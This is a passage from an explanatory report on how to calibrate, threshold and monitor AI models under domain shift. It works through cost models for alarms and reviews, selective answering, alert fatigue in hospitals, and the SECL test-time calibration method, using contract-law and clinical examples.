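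Epic has since developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results are better, but performance still varied a lot between institutions, and many alerts were for patients who didn't have sepsis. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

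At a new hospital, any difference from the developer's data is present from the first day. A standard martingale that starts with the hospital's own patients would use their data as its baseline, as in the simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The hospital therefore needs to test the model on labelled cases before relying on a monitor to detect later changes. This test should measure calibration as well as AUROC.

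The labels can also mislead. If an alert leads doctors to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the monitor would count a useful warning as an error. A rise in the measured error rate could then mean that staff have begun to respond faster. The hospital would have to record treatments as well as outcomes to find out whether this had happened.

Monitoring after release is also becoming a legal duty. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime. The article doesn't prescribe a statistical test. Some of the data may come from the organisations that use the system, so the provider of a model that predicts sepsis could depend on hospitals to report which patients developed it.

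## Setting alarm thresholds and comparing the costs of the three strategies

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, and every false alarm takes up time that a lawyer could spend correcting a wrong answer. Suppose the law firm's model receives 10,000 questions, of which 200 are outside its reliable range. The firm has set its monitor to accept 95% of familiar questions, so the monitor raises 490 false alarms on the other 9,800. If it also catches 90% of the 200, it raises 670 alarms in total, of which only 180 (27%) are correct.

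Many of the monitors described earlier miss far more. One with an FPR@95 of 60% misses 120 of the 200 unfamiliar questions. It raises 570 alarms, of which 80 (14%) are correct. At five minutes per alarm, a lawyer spends 36 minutes for each unfamiliar question found, compared with 19 minutes using the better monitor.

If a share $\pi$ of the questions is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the familiar ones, the share of alarms that are right is

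$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If the share of unfamiliar inputs rose from 2% to 20%, 82% of the better monitor's alarms would be correct. With its threshold unchanged, a monitor can therefore look poor when few inputs are unfamiliar and excellent after the firm's new clients bring in more of them.

The model may still answer an unfamiliar question correctly. If it gives wrong answers to half of the unfamiliar questions and 5% of the familiar ones, about 115 of the better monitor's 670 alarms (17%) are for wrong answers. Checking the flagged answers pays off if a wrong answer costs more than about six times as much as a check, compared with 17 times for questions picked at random.

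*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this kind of calculation for language models that check other work. Giving the checker a detailed record of how the work was done cut its miss rate from 1.4% to 0% but raised its false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The record is worth including only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

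### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The firm can also set a confidence threshold and let the model answer only when its confidence is above it. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. A *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

Suppose the model's confidence on 1,000 contract questions is now calibrated. It assigns 90% confidence to 400 answers, 60% to another 400 and 25% to the remaining 200. If it answers everything, its risk is 35%. Withholding the 200 least confident answers lowers coverage to 80% and risk to 25%. Keeping only the 400 most confident answers lowers coverage to 40% and risk to 10%.

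A better confidence score lowers the whole curve and the area under it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B on school science questions. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 36.9% when the score was an average of token likelihoods and 27.1% when it came from the model checking its own answers. The gain was smaller on questions about common misconceptions. A model trained to abstain has no adjustable threshold, so it gives only one point on the graph. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares such models against confidence thresholding at equal coverage.

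The curve shows which combinations are possible, but the choice between them depends on costs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* traces rules for this choice to work by Chow in 1970. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, $C_w$ the cost of a wrong answer, $C_r$ the cost of a review and $C_a$ the cost of giving the client no answer. If reviewers miss a share $m$ of wrong answers, the expected costs are

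$$\text{answer: } (1-p)\,C_w \qquad \text{review: } C_r + m(1-p)\,C_w \qquad \text{abstain: } C_a$$

and the firm picks the lowest. Reviewers do miss errors. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that untrained people caught about 80% of a face-recognition system's false matches at its strictest setting. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for people to spot, so $m$ may rise as a system improves.

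Suppose a wrong answer costs the firm £200, a review £50 and an abstention £70, and reviewers miss 20% of wrong answers. The model should answer when its confidence is above 69%, pass the question to a lawyer between 50% and 69%, and decline below 50%. For the 1,000 questions, this policy costs £48,400, compared with £70,000 for answering everything and £64,000 for reviewing everything.

These cut-offs assume calibrated confidence. If the 400 answers with 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time, they would cost £32,000 instead of £8,000, and the rule would still send them straight to clients.

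### Selective answering when the domain changes

In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered every sentence from new filings, 34.3% of its outputs contained an error. When it answered only the 40% with the highest confidence, fewer than 2% did. On financial news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to roughly 15–25% when the model answered only a small share of the sentences. On general tweets, about 95% of outputs contained an error, and no confidence score could be used to pick out a reliable group large enough to be useful.

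The best score also changed with the domain. The probability of the whole output had an AUROC of 0.839 on filings but only 0.626 on tweets. The probability of just the names fell less, from 0.801 to 0.721. Zheng and colleagues think this is because most of the output is formatting, which the model writes with near certainty whatever the text. Output consistency was better calibrated than either, but took six times as much computation. On news and tweets, accuracy also dropped among the outputs it rated most confident, which are the ones a firm would let through.

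Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested whether a threshold can keep the error rate below a chosen limit. Their models choose from a list of options, and they set the threshold in three steps:

1. On half of the labelled data, they train a score that predicts errors from the option probabilities and the number of options.
2. On the other half, they try thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if the upper 90% confidence limit on its error rate is below the target.
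3. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

With a 10% error target, a threshold passes only if at most 5 of 100 answers are wrong. The procedure guarantees the target with 90% probability, but only for questions like the labelled ones.

The researchers then tested it on nine shifted question sets, with three training runs each. The error rate exceeded 10% in 5 of the 27 tests for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and in 3 for one with 4 billion. When thresholds used only the top option's probability, the counts were 15 and 5. The learned score lowered risk by reducing coverage, letting the smaller model answer only 38% of the shifted questions and the larger one 56%. Bank customers' requests and financial tweets were especially hard, and 30% to 60% of the smaller model's choices on them were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in.

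### How reviewers respond to frequent alarms

The cost calculation assumes that reviewers examine every alarm with the same care. Hospitals have the most experience with how people respond to alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which reported negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, and some staff switched them off.

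According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. The article describes a medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept them. In a UK study cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and can't show that the number of alerts was the cause.

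Overriding an alert may be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate or concern a known exception. If only 14% of alarms are correct, a lawyer who dismisses most of them is usually right, but may also dismiss some of the correct ones.

A monitor that catches fewer unfamiliar questions can therefore be more useful. If lawyers properly check only half of the better monitor's 670 alarms, they will find 90 of the 200 unfamiliar questions. A stricter threshold might catch only 60% of the unfamiliar questions but flag just 1% of the familiar ones. It would raise 218 alarms, 55% of them correct, and lawyers who properly checked them all would find 120 unfamiliar questions.

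*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* suggests that busy doctors might accept very accurate alarms without checking them, although its participants had not used AI-based alerts. Economic studies can leave out the cost of checking alarms. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, for example, assumed that clinicians would reassess patients after false alarms but assigned no separate cost to doing so.

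### SECL: training only after a shift

A monitor can also trigger a correction instead of a review. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, do this with a method called SECL. It trains a model's stated confidence while the model is in use, without any correct answers:

1. A monitor tracks the entropy of the model's token probabilities. It adds up how far the entropy exceeds its running average and raises an alarm when the total has climbed far enough above its lowest point.
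2. After an alarm, SECL uses the next 50 questions for training. It asks the original model whether its answer $a$ is true, then asks the same about the alternatives. If $P(x)$ is the probability of "true" for answer $x$, the target confidence is

$$c^* = \frac{P(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_x P(x)^{1/\tau}}$$

3. If the stated confidence $c$ is more than one ten-point bin away from $c^*$, a small update moves it towards $c^*$, aiming for a change of at most 7.5 points.
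4. SECL keeps these updates and stops training until the next alarm.

(The formula follows the paper's appendix. The version in its main text could not produce the high confidences the paper reports.)

For example, suppose the model states 90% confidence that the English time limit is four years. Asked about each option separately, it gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for four years, 0.8 for six, 0.5 for three and 0.3 for twelve. With $\tau = 1$, the target is $0.9/2.5 = 36\%$, so SECL trains the model to state 82.5% on this question. Comparing the options shows that the model rates six years almost as likely as four.

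The researchers tested SECL on a stream of 2,000 questions, with 500 each on school mathematics, general exams, school science and common misconceptions. The table gives figures before and after SECL. The last column gives the pooled ECE when the four sets came in reverse order.

| Model | Questions used for training | Pooled ECE | Average ECE within sets | Pooled AUROC | Pooled ECE, reverse order |
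|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.6% | 0.170 / 0.050 | 0.198 / 0.079 | 0.510 / 0.587 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6% | 0.225 / 0.083 | 0.225 / 0.106 | 0.684 / 0.643 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.9% | 0.256 / 0.056 | 0.273 / 0.191 | 0.558 / 0.548 | 0.149 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 8.0% | 0.251 / 0.110 | 0.252 / 0.174 | 0.600 / 0.521 | 0.173 |

SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the questions and lowered the pooled ECE by 56% to 78%. But pooling lets errors in different domains cancel out, as in the clinical and contract example. Averaging the paper's figures for the four sets gives a smaller reduction, between 30% and 60%. After SECL, Gemma's pooled ECE was 0.056, but its ECE on mathematics was still 0.356. On school science, calibration worsened for all four models.

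The method adds fairly little computation. A question used for training takes about 15 times as much as an ordinary one, but the average over the stream was only 1.8 to 4.6 times as much. Computing $c^*$ for every question would take six times as much. Temperature scaling with labelled answers gave a lower pooled ECE than SECL on all four models, though only slightly lower on two. For Llama 3.2 3B, it did so by squeezing every confidence into the range 44% to 56%, which would be little help in deciding what to review.

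SECL works only if the model's judgments of answers are better calibrated than its stated confidence. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the target confidence was slightly worse calibrated than the stated one, so SECL had no better signal to train on. Results can also worsen over time. On a stream of 4,000 questions, Phi's ECE was 0.259 with SECL and 0.192 without it. Because the model keeps changing, Hedna and colleagues advise developers in regulated fields to log each alarm and save the updated weights.

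### How errors of detector and correction compound

A correction triggered by a monitor can fail because the monitor misses a question or because the correction doesn't work. Suppose the firm uses the weaker monitor, which catches 80 of the 200 unfamiliar questions, and a correction that works on 70% of those. The confidence is then fixed on 56 questions and remains unreliable on 144. The 490 false alarms also trigger the correction. If it lowers a well-calibrated confidence of 80% to 65% on these questions, the cost rule sends all of them to a lawyer, at a total cost of £24,500.

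SECL's results show both kinds of failure. When the question sets came in reverse order, the monitor triggered training on 62.6% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, instead of 12.6%. The researchers think this contributed to the model's much higher ECE. When they replaced the training target with output consistency for Llama 3.2 3B and left the rest of the method unchanged, ECE rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 without any training. Training on a bad target after a correct alarm can therefore do more harm than having no alarm.

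Detecting a shift doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. A study by She and colleagues tested five ways to correct confidence on specialist medical questions. Their classifier could distinguish these questions from the licensing exam, but the best correction raised the AUROC only from 0.506 to 0.507. When Saeed and colleagues added distance from familiar inputs to their error score, the score missed its error targets more often. Distant questions were usually answered wrongly in the data used to fit the score, but not in all of the test sets.

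Distance was more useful for monitoring the stream. In simulated streams, a distance-based monitor detected 97% to 98% of switches to a new domain, but none of the changes that affected only how often each option was correct. A test that counted how often the model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of those. When either monitor raised an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold. On general exam questions, this reduced the share of streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

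Adding monitors helps less if they miss the same errors. If an input monitor misses 60 of 100 wrong answers and an answer monitor misses 50, about 30 errors get past both when the misses are unrelated, but the number could be anywhere from 10 to 50 depending on how much they overlap. Both monitors would probably miss the English time limit, because the question looks familiar and the model gives the same answer each time. The firm should therefore test a combined system as a whole.

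### The costs side by side

The table compares the strategies, with fine-tuning and recalibration as two forms of domain-specific correction.

| | Broad training data | Domain fine-tuning | Recalibration | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | None for pretraining, some to check the result | Hundreds to thousands, plus fresh ones for testing | About 350 per domain to check accuracy, none for agreement methods | None for input monitors, many for probes and error-rate tests |
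| Training cost | Highest, as part of pretraining | A training run for each new base model | Usually seconds | None, or a small classifier |
| Cost per query | No extra | No extra | Almost none | Almost none for probes, about tenfold for semantic entropy, plus reviews |
| What the developer must know in advance | Roughly what users will ask | The domain and its correct answers | The domain of each question, or the expected mixture | Which inputs count as familiar, or what errors look like |
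| Typical failure | Overconfidence in rare domains and on changed facts | Inflated confidence, also outside the domain | A correction applied in the wrong domain | Missed near-domain questions and repeated mistakes, false alarms |
| Visible when it happens? | No | No, unless someone checks fresh answers | No, unless someone checks new answers | False alarms are visible on review, misses are not |

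Users can see almost none of these failures when they happen. With every strategy, it is therefore worth the cost to check a small random sample of answers, regardless of their confidence or whether a monitor flagged them. Without this sample, the firm can measure how many of its alarms are right but not how many errors it misses.

### Three deployments

When the firm knows its domain and has labelled questions, as with American contracts, it should first correct the model's confidence. Fine-tuning makes sense if the answers also need to improve, but the firm should recalibrate afterwards because fine-tuning changes the model's confidence. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting from the original model lowered the smaller model's average ECE on shifted questions from 0.289 to 0.126, and temperature scaling then lowered it to 0.087. The firm can then set thresholds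 based on its costs and add a simple input monitor for questions from other fields. It should also keep checking a random sample to detect changes in the law.

The firm also needs enough labelled questions to judge updates. Saeed and colleagues accept a fine-tuning update only if it clearly improves accuracy on held-out questions. With 80 questions, their rule correctly rejected training that brought no benefit. It also rejected updates to the larger model that appeared to raise accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 questions were too few to confirm the gain.

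Suppose the firm instead expects Australian contract questions but has no correct answers for them. It could borrow the correction from English contracts or use agreement between repeated answers, but it can't tell how well either works, so a lawyer should review all answers at first. Checking 100 random ones takes about eight hours and estimates accuracy to within roughly 9 points, which is enough to reveal a 30-point error in confidence. As the firm starts to automate answers, it can apply the strictest threshold from its known domains. In a later analysis of their own data, Saeed and colleagues found that using the stricter of two thresholds for every question led to the fewest missed error targets. SECL is an option if the model passes the test that Qwen failed, but running that test also requires labelled answers.

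For an open-ended assistant, nobody can list the domains in advance. Broad training data and general training in stating confidence are the best foundation, because they add little or no computation to each answer and don't require the assistant to identify the domain. A probe can check every answer with little extra computation, and semantic entropy can be reserved for questions where a mistake would be serious. People can't review all the alarms, because with a million questions a day, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 50,000 checks, or more than 4,000 hours of work, every day.

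The assistant therefore needs an automatic fallback, such as looking up sources or telling the user that it isn't sure. She and her colleagues recommend that the assistant use its confidence to decide when to look things up only in domains where someone has tested that confidence, and look things up by default elsewhere. The developer can extend the tested domains by checking a random sample of answers on common or high-risk subjects. Counting how often each subject comes up would also show when the mix of questions has changed and average confidence needs checking again.
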